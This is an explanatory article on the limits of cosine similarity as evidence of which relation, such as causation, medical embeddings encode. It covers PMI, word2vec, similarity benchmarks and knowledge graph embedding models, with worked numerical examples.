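# What cosine similarity can and cannot show about the relations an embedding encodes

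## Embeddings, cosine similarity and relational knowledge

An embedding is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that a model learns for a word, a concept or a whole text. Search engines and language models compute with these vectors rather than with the words themselves. No single number has a readable meaning, so researchers have to check indirectly what a model has captured. They often take two concepts that people know to be related and test whether their vectors point in nearly the same direction. They measure this with cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

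Beam, Kompa and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Concept Embeddings Learned from Massive Sources of Multimodal Medical Data*, built embeddings for 108,477 medical concepts and used cosine similarity to test, among other things, whether the embeddings captured which conditions cause which. Chang, Balažević and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmark and Best Practices for Biomedical Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, objected that cosine similarity measures how close two concepts are but not how they are related. Judging this objection requires knowing where the vectors come from.

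### From counts to vectors

Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists proposed this idea, the distributional hypothesis, in the 1950s. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates it with the word "ongchoi". Someone who doesn't know the word but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, as spinach is, can guess that it's a leafy green.

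A computer can exploit the same evidence by counting. The simplest method fills a table with one row for each word and one column for each possible neighbour, and each cell holds the number of times the two occurred within, say, four words of each other. Every row is then already a vector. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
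| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Raw counts favour common words, which occur near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words meet with how often they would meet by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

Here P(w, c) is the share of all counted pairs that consist of word w and neighbour c, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares that contain each of them. Suppose a collection of texts yields a million pairs, 1,000 of them with w and 500 with c. Chance alone would produce half a meeting. If the two in fact meet 50 times, the ratio is 100 and the PMI, in natural logarithms, is about 4.6. A PMI of zero means that they meet exactly as often as chance predicts. (Beam and colleagues print the formula without its logarithm, evidently a slip, since their next step subtracts a logarithm from it.)

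Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released word2vec in 2013. Its skip-gram method gives each word two vectors, one for its role as the target, which starts out random, and one for its role as a neighbour. It then runs through a text, adjusting the vectors so that they predict which words occur near which. At "a tablespoon of apricot jam", it raises the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) of the target vector for "apricot" and the neighbour vector for "jam". It also draws a few random "noise" words, such as "Tolstoy", and lowers the dot products of their neighbour vectors with the target vector for "apricot".

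In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that this procedure amounts to compressing a table of PMI values. Their argument is short. Write x for the dot product of w's target vector and c's neighbour vector, #(w, c) for the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) for the separate counts, |D| for the number of all pairs, and k for the number of noise words per real pair. Real occurrences push x up and noise words push it down, and the two forces balance when

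#(w, c) × σ(−x) = k × #(w) × #(c) / |D| × σ(x)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns a dot product into a probability. Since σ(x) / σ(−x) equals e^x, the solution is

x = log [ #(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) ] − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k

Training therefore drives each dot product towards the pair's PMI minus a constant. The match is exact only when the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to vary independently. With fewer dimensions the match is approximate, and training puts more weight on fitting frequent pairs.

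The proof implies that the table word2vec in effect factorises need not come from running text. Factorising a table here means finding short vectors whose dot products reproduce its entries. Beam and colleagues applied this to medicine, filling their table from 1.7 million journal articles, 20 million clinical notes and the insurance claims of 60 million people. They counted two concepts as co-occurring when both fell within the same ten words of an article or the same 30 days of a patient's records. They set negative PMI values to zero, an approximation Levy and Goldberg had proposed because a pair that never occurs together has a PMI of minus infinity. They then factorised the table by singular value decomposition, a standard method from linear algebra. The resulting embeddings, cui2vec, describe each concept with 500 numbers instead of a row of more than 100,000.

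One detail of the recipe bears on how to read a cosine. Beam and colleagues added each concept's target vector to its neighbour vector. When one multiplies out the dot product of two such sums, some terms approximate the PMI of the two concepts and others grow when the two keep similar company. So a pair in cui2vec can come out close because its members appear together, or because both appear alongside the same third things. (Even the second effect rests partly on intuition: Levy and Goldberg remark that they knew of no formal proof that skip-gram training gives similar words a high dot product.)

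The count also doesn't depend on what the writer asserts about the pair. A sentence reporting that a sting caused an illness adds one to the cell, and so does a sentence reporting that doctors ruled the sting out. In Beam and colleagues' example of their text processing, even the phrase "resulting from" becomes a concept code, C0678226, which can co-occur with other concepts like any other code.

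### The angle between two vectors

For two vectors a and b of the same length, the cosine is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the dot product and |a|, the length of a in the geometric sense, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Counts are never negative, so a cosine between rows of counts cannot fall below 0. Learned embeddings have negative entries and can use the whole range.

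In the table above, the dot product of "digital" and "information" is 5 × 5 + 1,683 × 3,982 + 1,670 × 3,325 = 12,254,481. Their vectors have lengths of about 2,371 and 5,188, and dividing the dot product by the product of these lengths gives a cosine of 0.996. For "cherry" and "information", the dot product is 40,716 and the lengths are about 442 and 5,188, so the cosine is 0.018. "Cherry" and "digital" have a dot product of 19,014, less than half as large, but their cosine is also 0.018. "Information" is more frequent than "digital", so its vector is longer, and dividing by the lengths removes the effect of that difference.

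A high cosine means that the components of two vectors have similar proportions. Here, "proximity" means closeness in this sense, whatever produced it.

### Medical concepts and the links between them

Medical language often has many names for the same concept, which makes counting difficult. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine maintains, collects names from many vocabularies and gives each concept a single identifier. For example, the identifier for "jellyfish sting" is C0241955. The May 2026 release contains about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 vocabularies (National Library of Medicine, *UMLS 2026AA Release Available*, 2026).

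The UMLS also assigns each concept at least one semantic type, as the National Library of Medicine's *UMLS Reference Manual* (2009) explains. For example, the antibiotics metronidazole and clofazimine both belong to the type "pharmacologic substance". The UMLS combines these types into broader semantic groups, such as "chemicals and drugs", "disorders" and "procedures". The groups cover 99.5 per cent of all concepts, according to the library's *UMLS Semantic Network*.

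One vocabulary inside the UMLS is SNOMED CT, which Chang and colleagues describe as the most widely used clinical terminology in the world. Besides terms it contains relations, specific and named links between concepts. A fact of this kind fits into a triple of head concept, relation and tail concept:

(jellyfish sting, causes, Irukandji syndrome)

(abciximab, may treat, myocardial ischemia)

A knowledge graph is a collection of such triples, or equivalently a network in which every arrow has a label. The graph that Chang and colleagues extracted from SNOMED CT has 293,884 concepts, 170 types of relation and a little over two million triples. They trained knowledge graph embeddings on it. These models learn parameters for the relations as well as vectors for the concepts, so they can score a whole triple.

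SNOMED CT has more than one way to record a cause. The attribute "causative agent" identifies the organism, substance, object or physical force that directly causes a condition. SNOMED International's *Clinical Finding Defining Attributes* excludes carriers, such as the mosquito that transmits malaria. If the cause is another disorder, an event or a procedure, SNOMED International's *Disorder Combination Modeling* prescribes "due to" instead. Two relations that a layperson would call "causes" therefore join different pairs of categories.

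### Probes and benchmarks

One way to test whether an existing set of embeddings distinguishes drugs from diseases is to train a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method: the model is frozen, and a second, usually small, model is trained to predict the property of interest from the vectors the first one produces. Chang and colleagues used a probe to predict the semantic types of about 39,000 concepts. They trained a single linear layer on nine tenths of the concepts and checked its predictions on the rest.

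A trained probe may score well because of what it learned in training rather than what the embeddings encode. Belinkov describes a control by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who replaced the true labels with random ones, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. Some probes, especially the more flexible ones, still did well. Even when a probe does find real information in the embeddings, the original model may not use it.

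Comparing cosines directly avoids the first problem because it involves no training. Belinkov classes methods that compute distances directly from the representations as "parameter-less" probes. But the experimenter has to decide beforehand what form the information will take. A cosine measures only the angle between two whole vectors. If a model encoded causation in some other pattern, say in a few of each vector's 500 numbers, a trained probe might find it even if the cosine was unremarkable. So a low cosine is poor evidence that a relation is absent.

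A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Beam and colleagues assembled one from lists of comorbid conditions (diseases that often accompany one another), causes and their results, drugs and the conditions they treat or prevent, and concepts of the same semantic type, along with 566 pairs that resident physicians had rated for similarity or relatedness. Every part of the benchmark is scored directly from cosines. For the lists of known pairs, the test is whether a pair's cosine is unusually high compared with those of random pairs. The causal pairs come from the UMLS, which gives each relation a name and a direction, but each pair is still scored by the angle between its two vectors.

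### What relational knowledge lets one answer

Relational knowledge in an embedding is information in the vectors, or in their accompanying parameters, that identifies which relation holds between two concepts and in which direction. To make this concrete, we can ask what someone with only the model and no medical training could work out from it.

Someone with relational knowledge of two terms should be able to name the relation between them. For example, abciximab, a drug that keeps blood platelets from clumping, is linked to myocardial ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. A doctor needs to know whether the drug treats the condition, causes it or is dangerous for people who have it.

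The direction of the relation also matters. Stings cause the syndrome, not the reverse, so a model that rated both orders alike would have the fact only partly right, even if it had the correct verb.

To encode a relation, a model must also distinguish the pairs for which it holds from the many other pairs of the same types. Embeddings might put drugs in one region and disorders in another, and one could learn from this that drugs typically treat disorders. But that knowledge alone would not distinguish abciximab from metronidazole as a treatment for myocardial ischemia.

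Irukandji syndrome is a painful and sometimes dangerous illness caused by the stings of certain small jellyfish, mostly in the waters off northern Australia. Beam and colleagues pair it with "jellyfish sting" as their example of a known cause and its result. Articles about the syndrome will mention stings, so training on co-occurrence is likely to place the two terms close together. It might place "vinegar" just as close, because vinegar is a common first aid for such stings, though it doesn't cause the syndrome. The closeness of "jellyfish sting" and "Irukandji syndrome" therefore doesn't show that the model has learned that one causes the other.

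## Similarity, relatedness and causation are different properties

Psychologists usually call two concepts semantically similar if they share features or belong to the same category. Brown, Yee and colleagues, in *Investigating the Extent to which Distributional Semantics Models Capture a Broad Range*, give the example of cars and trucks, which both have wheels, run on roads and count as vehicles. Two concepts are related if they are associated in any way. Cars are related to trucks, but also to tyres and crashes, which don't resemble cars.

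Causation is narrower than relatedness and has a direction. One thing causes another if bringing about the first would make the second happen, or make it more likely.

All similar pairs and all causal pairs are related. But a pair can be similar without being causal, causal without being similar, or both at once. Nausea can lead to vomiting, for instance, and the two are also alike, since both are symptoms of an upset stomach. Some harder cases:

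| Pair | Similar? | Related? | Does one cause the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, tea | yes | yes | no |
| coffee, cup | no | yes | no |
| hot, cold | depends on the definition | yes | no |
| influenza virus, influenza | no | yes | yes, the virus causes the disease |
| emphysema, bladder cancer | only in that both are diseases | yes | no |

"Hot" and "cold" both describe temperature and differ in only one respect, so they would count as very similar if similarity were measured by shared features. Someone who takes similarity to mean sameness of meaning would consider them almost completely dissimilar.

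Smoking raises the risk of both emphysema and bladder cancer, so people with one of these diseases are more likely than average to have the other. But a drug that prevented emphysema in smokers wouldn't protect them from bladder cancer.

### Appearing together and keeping the same company

Training on co-occurrence tends to bring all five pairs close together, and it can do so in two ways. Some words appear near each other, as "coffee" and "cup" do, which is called first-order co-occurrence. In second-order co-occurrence, two words appear near the same third words, whether or not they appear near each other. For example, "coffee" and "tea" both occur with "drink", "milk" and "pour". The cosine of 0.996 between "digital" and "information" in the table of Wikipedia counts was purely second-order, because neither word was a column in that table and so their co-occurrence with each other didn't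 enter the calculation.

Similar words tend to share neighbours (second-order co-occurrence) because they can replace each other in a sentence. Words related in other ways tend to appear together (first-order co-occurrence). These patterns have exceptions. "Coffee" and "tea" are similar, but they also appear together on menus. "Hot" and "cold" fit into nearly the same sentences about water or weather, and they often appear side by side. "Influenza virus" and "influenza" appear in the same articles and share neighbours such as "vaccine" and "outbreak". "Emphysema" and "bladder cancer" can end up close in the embedding without ever appearing together, because both appear with "smoking".

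Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space*, proved a result that makes this precise for a simplified model of text. In the model every document is a mixture of topics, and each word in it is an independent draw from that mixture. One can then construct embeddings in which the dot product of the vectors for two words w and c is exactly

P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) − 1

This is the rate at which the two words co-occur, relative to chance, minus one, so it reflects first-order co-occurrence. The distance between the two vectors is a second-order measure because it depends on how each word's use is spread over the topics. Words spread over the topics in the same proportions get identical vectors.

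Suppose a collection of texts has three topics of equal size and each document covers only one. "Virus" makes up 40, 10 and 2 of every 10,000 words in the three topics, and "influenza" makes up 20, 5 and 1. The product of the two rates averages (40 × 20 + 10 × 5 + 2 × 1) / 3 = 284. If the words were independent, that average would equal the product of their average rates, 17.33 × 8.67, or about 150. The words therefore occur together 1.89 times as often as chance predicts, and their dot product is 0.89. Since "virus" is twice as common as "influenza" in every topic, their vectors are identical and their cosine is 1. A word such as "vaccine" with the same rates as "influenza" would also get this vector, although vaccines prevent the disease that the virus causes.

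Real embeddings are less exact. Word2vec approximates a table that contains logarithms of these ratios. Freyaldenhoven shows that even embeddings matching the table exactly would preserve the same distances only up to a bounded distortion. Real writers also don't choose words independently of one another.

Training settings can shift the balance between similarity and other kinds of relatedness. Brown and colleagues compared 84 models with 19 sets of human ratings. Skip-gram models with a context window of two or seven words on each side best matched ratings of similarity. For other kinds of relatedness, the ten best models all used GloVe, another method that learns vectors from co-occurrence counts, and wider windows generally helped. Beam and colleagues used a very wide window of 30 days for patients' records, so cui2vec probably reflects relatedness at least as much as similarity.

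No choice of window isolates a particular relation. For verbs such as "arrest", Brown and colleagues had separate ratings of how commonly a given kind of person performs the action and how commonly they undergo it. Their models couldn't distinguish the two roles, so the researchers kept the higher rating, which made both police officers and criminals good matches for "arrest".

A low cosine doesn't prove that two words are unrelated. People gave "birthday" and "food" nearly the highest possible rating, because birthday parties usually involve food, but the models gave the pair a low score. The word "food" also appears in many contexts that have nothing to do with birthdays.

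### Datasets that separate the properties

WordSim-353, which Lev Finkelstein and colleagues published in 2002, consists of 353 word pairs with average human ratings. Papers describe the ratings differently. Baroni and Lenci (2011), in *How we BLESSed distributional semantic evaluation*, say the scale measures similarity, while Brown and colleagues write that participants judged whether the words were related in any manner. The pairs "journey" and "voyage" and "closet" and "clothes" both scored high.

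Baroni and Lenci report that, of the 174 pairs with above-median ratings, 17 were synonyms, 28 were a category and one of its members, 30 were two members of the same category, 6 were a part and a whole, and one was a word paired with itself. The other 92 pairs, more than half, were related only by topic. A model that agreed well with the ratings might therefore have detected similarity, relatedness or a blend of the two.

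In 2009 Eneko Agirre and colleagues divided the collection by hand into 203 pairs for testing similarity and 252 for testing relatedness. The sets overlap because both include unrelated pairs, such as "king" and "cabbage", as controls. "Street" and "avenue" are in the similarity set, while "closet" and "clothes" are in the relatedness set. But the relatedness set also includes "treatment" and "recovery", which are plausibly cause and effect.

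In the instructions for SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs from 2015, Felix Hill and colleagues told raters that "cup" and "mug" are similar, whereas "car" and "crash" are only related. They also asked for low ratings for opposites, and "tiny" and "huge" got an extremely low average. Embeddings trained on co-occurrence tend to place opposites close together, so they tend to score poorly on these pairs. Brown and colleagues removed the opposites from the verb pairs before testing their models, which left 192 of the 222. SimLex-999 would also be a poor test of causal knowledge. A model that scored pairs exactly as the instructions require would give most causes and effects a low score, because most of them aren't alike.

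Baroni and Lenci's own dataset, BLESS, labels the relations between words instead of rating them. It pairs each of 200 concrete nouns with words that stand in one of five relations to it. For "alligator" these include "lizard" (another member of the same category), "animal" (the category), "mouth" (a part), "aquatic" (an attribute) and "swim" (an associated event). Each noun is also paired with random words about as frequent as the related words. Baroni and Lenci kept only the random words that every crowd worker who rated them considered unrelated to the noun.

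For each noun, they found the closest word in each class, then compared the classes across all 200 nouns. In a model that counted content words up to two places away, members of the same category came closest, followed by events and categories, then parts, then attributes, and finally random words. Widening the window to 20 words moved events clearly ahead of categories, parts and attributes. Same-category words also came first in a model that counted shared documents, though by a smaller margin. But in a model that included function words such as "the" among the neighbours, random nouns scored as high as categories and parts.

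These results describe whole classes of word pairs. The classes' scores overlap, so a single cosine doesn't show which class a pair belongs to. BLESS also has no class for causes, because its events are actions, such as things that alligators do or that people do with cars.

Medical datasets separate similarity from relatedness too. *Biomedical Concept Relatedness* (Schulz, Levy-Kramer and colleagues, 2020) gives liver failure and alcohol abuse as a pair that is related but not similar. It also describes UMNSRS, a 2010 dataset in which four raters judged 566 pairs of medical concepts for similarity and another four judged 587 pairs, largely the same ones, for relatedness. The raters had four seconds to score each pair on a touch-screen scale from 0 to 1,600, and were not given a definition of either property.

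To test software that finds relevant entries in patients' records, Schulz and colleagues took 3,630 pairs of concepts from the records of British general practices and had three doctors score each pair from 0 to 3. The dataset, EHR-RelB, includes definitions of the scores. A pair scores 1 if the concepts are correlated but may have no established link. It scores 2 if one leads to the other, as nausea leads to vomiting, or they have an established link, as obesity and ischemic heart disease do. It scores 3 if they always occur together or one can't happen without the other.

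Giving causes and other established links the same score makes sense for a search tool. A doctor who suspects liver failure wants to see a history of alcohol abuse, which could be a cause, and jaundice, which is a symptom. But a model could match the doctors' scores perfectly without encoding which pairs are causal.

### Embeddings trained on causes

Training embeddings on causal statements alone is one way to find out what ordinary embeddings lack. Sharp, Surdeanu and colleagues (2016), in *Creating Causal Embeddings for Question Answering with Minimal Supervision*, wrote 13 rules for finding explicit patterns such as "X led to Y" and applied them to a large archive of news text and the Simple English Wikipedia. This produced 815,233 phrase pairs, which they split into more than 3.6 million word pairs. When they checked about 250 of the phrase pairs by hand, roughly 44 per cent contained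 some irrelevant material.

They then trained a skip-gram model with one change, which was to treat the words in a word's effects as its "neighbours", wherever they appeared in the sentence. This gave each word one vector as a cause and another as an effect. They scored a possible causal pair by the cosine between the cause vector of one word and the effect vector of the other, so swapping the words changes the score. Another version added a second model, trained from effects to causes, and averaged the two models' scores.

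The test consisted of 1,730 pairs of nouns. Half paired a cause with its effect, such as dancing and happiness. The other half were related in one of eight other ways, such as juice and the grapefruit it comes from. The models had to rank the causal pairs above the rest, and detecting relatedness was not enough to do this because the other pairs were related too.

Ordinary skip-gram embeddings trained on the same texts did only slightly better than a random ordering, and Sharp and colleagues describe their performance as "near chance". The causal embeddings did better, and the versions that combined both directions did best. The results are reported as curves, with no single figure for the size of the gap. Looking pairs up in the extracted database was precise but covered only 35 per cent of the causal pairs, so the causal embeddings had generalised beyond the statements they were trained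 on.

The causal embeddings also use cosine similarity, but they were trained only on causal statements, with the roles of cause and effect kept separate. The test doesn't show that they get the direction of causation right, because all the non-causal pairs came from other relations and none was a reversed causal pair.

### Newer embeddings

The vectors inside a large language model depend on the surrounding text, so they might separate the properties better. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the open model Llama 3 70B a series of descriptions, each followed by the word it defines, and then a new description without its word. They extracted the vector the model formed just before producing the missing word, and compared the closeness between such vectors with human ratings from SimLex-999 and from MTurk-771,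 which focuses on relatedness.

The table shows how well two measures of closeness, cosine and rank correlation, agree with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Rank correlation replaces the numbers in each vector with their ranks before comparing the vectors. FastText is a set of ordinary word embeddings.

| | SimLex-999 (similarity) | MTurk-771 (relatedness) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, cosine | 0.705 | 0.668 |
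| Llama 3 70B, rank correlation | 0.771 | 0.755 |
| FastText | 0.464 | 0.753 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the cosine captures similarity "instead of relatedness", but their results don't support such a sharp contrast. The cosine's agreement with relatedness ratings is substantial, at 0.668. It differs by 0.037 from the agreement with similarity ratings, which come from a dataset with different words and different raters. The improvement over FastText on similarity is large and looks real. But neither dataset singles out causal pairs, so the study doesn't show whether the new vectors distinguish causes from other associations.

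Some developers want to use closeness to find causes. In *Correlation Is Not Enough*, Biswas, Gupta and Mukherjee (2026) describe their company's system for keeping a graph of the events in a person's life. If two events have no link but their embeddings are close, the system evaluates whether to add a causal link. They found three standard biomedical language models unfit for this. Depending on the model, pairs of unrelated items from different fields had average cosines between 0.756 and 0.917, and a cortisol reading and stock-market volatility had a cosine between 0.773 and 0.932. The vectors of such models lie in a narrow cone, so almost any two point in similar directions.

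Biswas and colleagues retrained the models in two steps. The second step used a biomedical knowledge graph to move the embeddings of linked concepts closer together and those of concepts with neither a link nor a short path between them further apart. They then looked for the cosine threshold that best separated related from unrelated pairs. The F1 score, which combines the share of detected pairs that are truly related with the share of related pairs detected, was at most 72.7 per cent before retraining and 93.0 per cent after.

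This repair is useful, but it improves only the detection of relatedness. The links in the graph included "impacts", but also "child of", which connects a concept to its category. Biswas and colleagues also expected a high score for BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes that are similar but don't cause each other. None of their tests compares causes with events that are merely associated. They still conclude that getting from correlation to causation in a single person is "in large part, a matter of embedding geometry", which goes far beyond their evidence.

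### What closeness is still evidence of

Causes and effects are associated, though, so a method that detects associations can at least narrow the search for causes. The results above support this. In most of Baroni and Lenci's models, the true relations all scored above the random words. Schulz and colleagues found something similar with co-occurrence. They first drew pairs at random from those that had appeared in the same patient's record, and the doctors judged most of them unrelated. When they chose the pairs that appeared together most often, the doctors' scores were spread across the whole scale.

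The best evidence for the reply comes from a second experiment by Sharp and colleagues, who used embeddings to pick answers to 3,031 causal questions from Yahoo! Answers. A basic search method put the right answer first for 24.3 per cent of the questions. Adding causal embeddings raised this to 31.3 per cent, adding ordinary embeddings raised it to 34.6 per cent, and adding both raised it to 37.1 per cent. The ordinary embeddings had barely beaten chance at recognising causal pairs, but they helped more than the causal ones in answering causal questions, presumably because a good answer also has to be on the right topic.

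Closeness helps to distinguish causes from other associations only if causal pairs are close more often than other related pairs are. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Among related pairs,

odds of causation, given closeness = prior odds of causation × P(close | causal) / P(close | related but not causal)

Suppose 10 of 100 related pairs are causal, and 80 per cent of both the causal pairs and the others are close. A test for closeness then selects 8 causal pairs and 72 others, so the odds that a selected pair is causal are still one to nine. Sharp and colleagues found near-chance ranking, which suggests that ordinary embeddings are not far from this case.

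## Why a cosine cannot say which relation holds

Sharp and colleagues found near-chance ranking with one set of embeddings, and better embeddings might do better. Chang and colleagues raised a more general objection, which doesn't depend on how good the embeddings are. Some of its premises follow from the formula for the cosine. Others depend on how a model represents relations or how its developers trained it, and these are easier to dispute.

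### Swapping the two concepts

A dot product doesn't depend on the order of the vectors, and neither does the product of their lengths. So

cos(a, b) = cos(b, a)

A jellyfish sting can cause Irukandji syndrome, but the syndrome can't cause the sting. The cosine of "jellyfish sting" and "Irukandji syndrome" is the same in either order, so it can't show which one is the cause. If a test consists of true causal pairs and the same pairs reversed, any rule based only on the cosine will accept both versions of a pair or reject both. It will therefore get exactly half of the answers right, however good the embedding is.

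Holt (2019), in *Probabilistic Models of Relational Implication*, met this limit in the related task of deciding whether one relation implies another. If someone tutors at a university, for instance, they probably work for it, but most people who work for a university don't tutor there. Holt reported no results for symmetric scores on the part of the evaluation that tested direction, noting that they can do no better than chance there.

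The types of the concepts often show the direction of a relation, but the cosine doesn't. An influenza virus is an organism and influenza is a disease, so anyone who knows that the pair is causal can tell which is the cause. The types don't help when one disorder causes another, which is the case that SNOMED CT covers with "due to".

A better objection is that a concept can have one vector as a cause and another as an effect, as in the causal embeddings of Sharp and colleagues. The symmetry premise therefore applies only where each concept has a single vector, which is the case in cui2vec.

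### The missing relation

A triple consists of two entities and a relation, but cosine similarity uses only the embeddings of the two entities. The cosine between abciximab and myocardial ischemia is therefore the same whether we are asking if the drug treats the condition, causes it or resembles it.

Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, offer a way to see what is missing. In one family of knowledge graph embeddings, the score of a triple with head h, relation r and tail t is

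score(h, r, t) = hᵀ M_r t

where M_r is a square table of numbers, or matrix, that the model learns for the relation. Yang and colleagues point out that the cosine is a special case, in which the concept vectors have length 1 and the matrix is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Using the cosine thus amounts to using a model that has only one relation.

The evidence is against different relations occupying different ranges of cosine, since the classes of word pairs that Baroni and Lenci compared had overlapping scores. Nothing in the mathematics rules out separate ranges, though. If synonyms had cosines around 0.9, causal pairs around 0.6 and unrelated pairs around 0, a cosine of 0.6 would be good evidence of causation even though causation isn't part of the formula. But such ranges would still fail for pairs that stand in two relations at once. Painkillers treat headaches,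 for example, and taking them too often can cause headaches. The pair's cosine could fall in the ranges for both "treats" and "causes" only if those ranges overlapped, and a cosine in the overlap couldn't distinguish a drug that does both from a drug that does only one.

### Different features, same total

For vectors of length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries, so it doesn't show how much each entry contributed. In an embedding with two axes, one for "heart" and one for "drug", abciximab might be (0.71, 0.71), myocardial ischemia (1, 0) and the antibiotic metronidazole (0, 1). Abciximab then has a cosine of 0.71 with both myocardial ischemia, which it treats, and metronidazole, which is merely another drug. The first cosine comes entirely from the "heart" axis and the second entirely from the "drug" axis.

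The axes of real embeddings seldom have such clear meanings. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) looked for axes that are easier to interpret, using independent component analysis (ICA). ICA first standardises the vectors so that every axis varies equally and no two are correlated, then rotates them until the entries are as statistically independent as possible. Afterwards each word has large entries on only a few axes, and a reader can guess a label for an axis from the words with the highest values on it.

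In 300-dimensional GloVe embeddings, "ultraviolet" had an entry of 0.535 on an axis labelled "spectrum", and "light" had one of 0.554. Their product, 0.296, made up more than half of the pair's cosine of 0.485. The next largest contribution, from the "chemistry" axis, was 0.030. "Ultraviolet" and "spacecraft" had a cosine of 0.260, of which 0.155 came from an axis labelled "space". "Ultraviolet" is thus close to the two words for different reasons, which the cosines don't show.

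These reasons depend on the choice of axes, since a rotation leaves every cosine unchanged but divides it up differently. With the axes of principal component analysis (PCA), a more common method, the same 0.485 is the sum of many small products with no obvious meaning. But when Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA separately to GloVe and to four language models, including BERT and GPT-2, more than 100 axes matched across all five, while PCA produced no such matches. This suggests that the ICA axes aren't an artifact of the method.

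The separate products, if one can recover them, contain more information than the cosine, but they still don't identify the relation. They show only which features the two words share. Knowing that "ultraviolet" and "light" share the feature "spectrum" doesn't tell us whether one is a kind of the other, causes it or is used to detect it. Each product, like the cosine, is also the same whichever word comes first.

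### Relations as transformations

The cosine doesn't depend on the relation, and knowledge graph embeddings can learn a relation without keeping the concepts it links close together. For each relation, they learn a way to change or weight the vectors, and a triple scores well if the result fits. Four of the models that Chang and colleagues trained are examples.

TransE comes from Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*. It adds a vector r, which stands for the relation, to the head's vector and measures how far the result is from the tail's:

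score = −|h + r − t|

The best possible score is 0. Bordes and colleagues keep every concept vector at length 1, which ties the cosine of a perfectly fitting pair to the length of r. Since r is then t − h,

|r|² = |t|² + |h|² − 2(h · t) = 2 − 2 cos(h, t)

and so cos(h, t) = 1 − |r|² / 2.

If the head is (1, 0) and r is the short vector (−0.04, 0.28), the tail is (0.96, 0.28) and the cosine is 0.96. A longer r of (−1, 1) gives the tail (0, 1) and a cosine of 0, and an even longer r of (−1.6, 0.8) gives the tail (−0.6, 0.8) and a cosine of −0.6. All three are perfect fits because the head plus r equals the tail exactly, and Bordes and colleagues put no limit on the length of r. Knowing the length as well as the cosine still wouldn't identify the relation, since (−1, −1) is as long as (−1, 1) and also gives a cosine of 0, but leads to the tail (0, −1).

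In TransE, a short r is more naturally read as "resembles" than as "causes". If a relation always holds in both directions, as resemblance does, then h + r = t and t + r = h, and adding the two equations shows that r must be zero. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019) note in *RotatE* that this pushes concepts with a symmetric relation close together.

Their own model, RotatE, uses rotations instead. Its vectors have complex numbers as entries, and one can picture a complex number as an arrow in a plane. Multiplying it by a complex number of length 1 turns the arrow without stretching it. The score is

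score = −|h ∘ r − t|

where ∘ multiplies matching entries and every entry of r has length 1. Suppose there is only one entry, the head is the arrow (1, 0) and the relation is a turn of 90 degrees. The tail (0, 1) fits perfectly, and its cosine with the head is 0. A relation that turns arrows by 10 degrees would have perfectly fitting pairs with a cosine of 0.98. A turn of 180 degrees gives −1, the lowest possible cosine, and it represents a symmetric relation, because turning an arrow halfway round twice brings it back to where it began.

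DistMult, the model that Yang and colleagues proposed, treats the relation as a list of weights:

score = r₁h₁t₁ + r₂h₂t₂ + …

The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. DistMult scores this pair 2 with the relation (1, −1), 0 with (1, 1) and −2 with (−1, 1), so it can give one relation a high score and another a low score for the same pair. But a score that includes the relation doesn't necessarily reflect its direction. Swapping the two vectors doesn't change a DistMult score, so a model that gives "sting causes syndrome" a high score gives "syndrome causes sting" the same one.

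Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, solved this with ComplEx. It keeps DistMult's sum but uses complex numbers and replaces each entry of the tail by its conjugate, the mirror image of the arrow in the horizontal axis:

score = Re(r₁h₁t̄₁ + r₂h₂t̄₂ + …)

Re keeps only the horizontal part of the result. Swapping the head and the tail leaves the score unchanged if the entries of r are real, and reverses its sign if they are purely imaginary, meaning that their arrows are vertical.

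The following table gives one well-fitting triple for each model. The entry i is the imaginary unit, the arrow (0, 1).

| Model | Head | Relation | Tail | Score | Score when swapped | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | −2.83 | 0 |
| RotatE | (1, 0) | turn by 90° | (0, 1) | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| DistMult | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| ComplEx | (1, 0) | i | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

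DistMult's results seem to be evidence against the importance of symmetry, because it ignores direction and still outperformed TransE, which can represent direction. Yang and colleagues hid the head or the tail of known facts and had each model rank all the candidates. On FB15k, a set of general facts from the database Freebase, DistMult put the right answer in the top ten 57.7 per cent of the time and TransE 53.9 per cent. On WordNet, a database of relations between word senses, the figures were 94.2 and 90.9 per cent.

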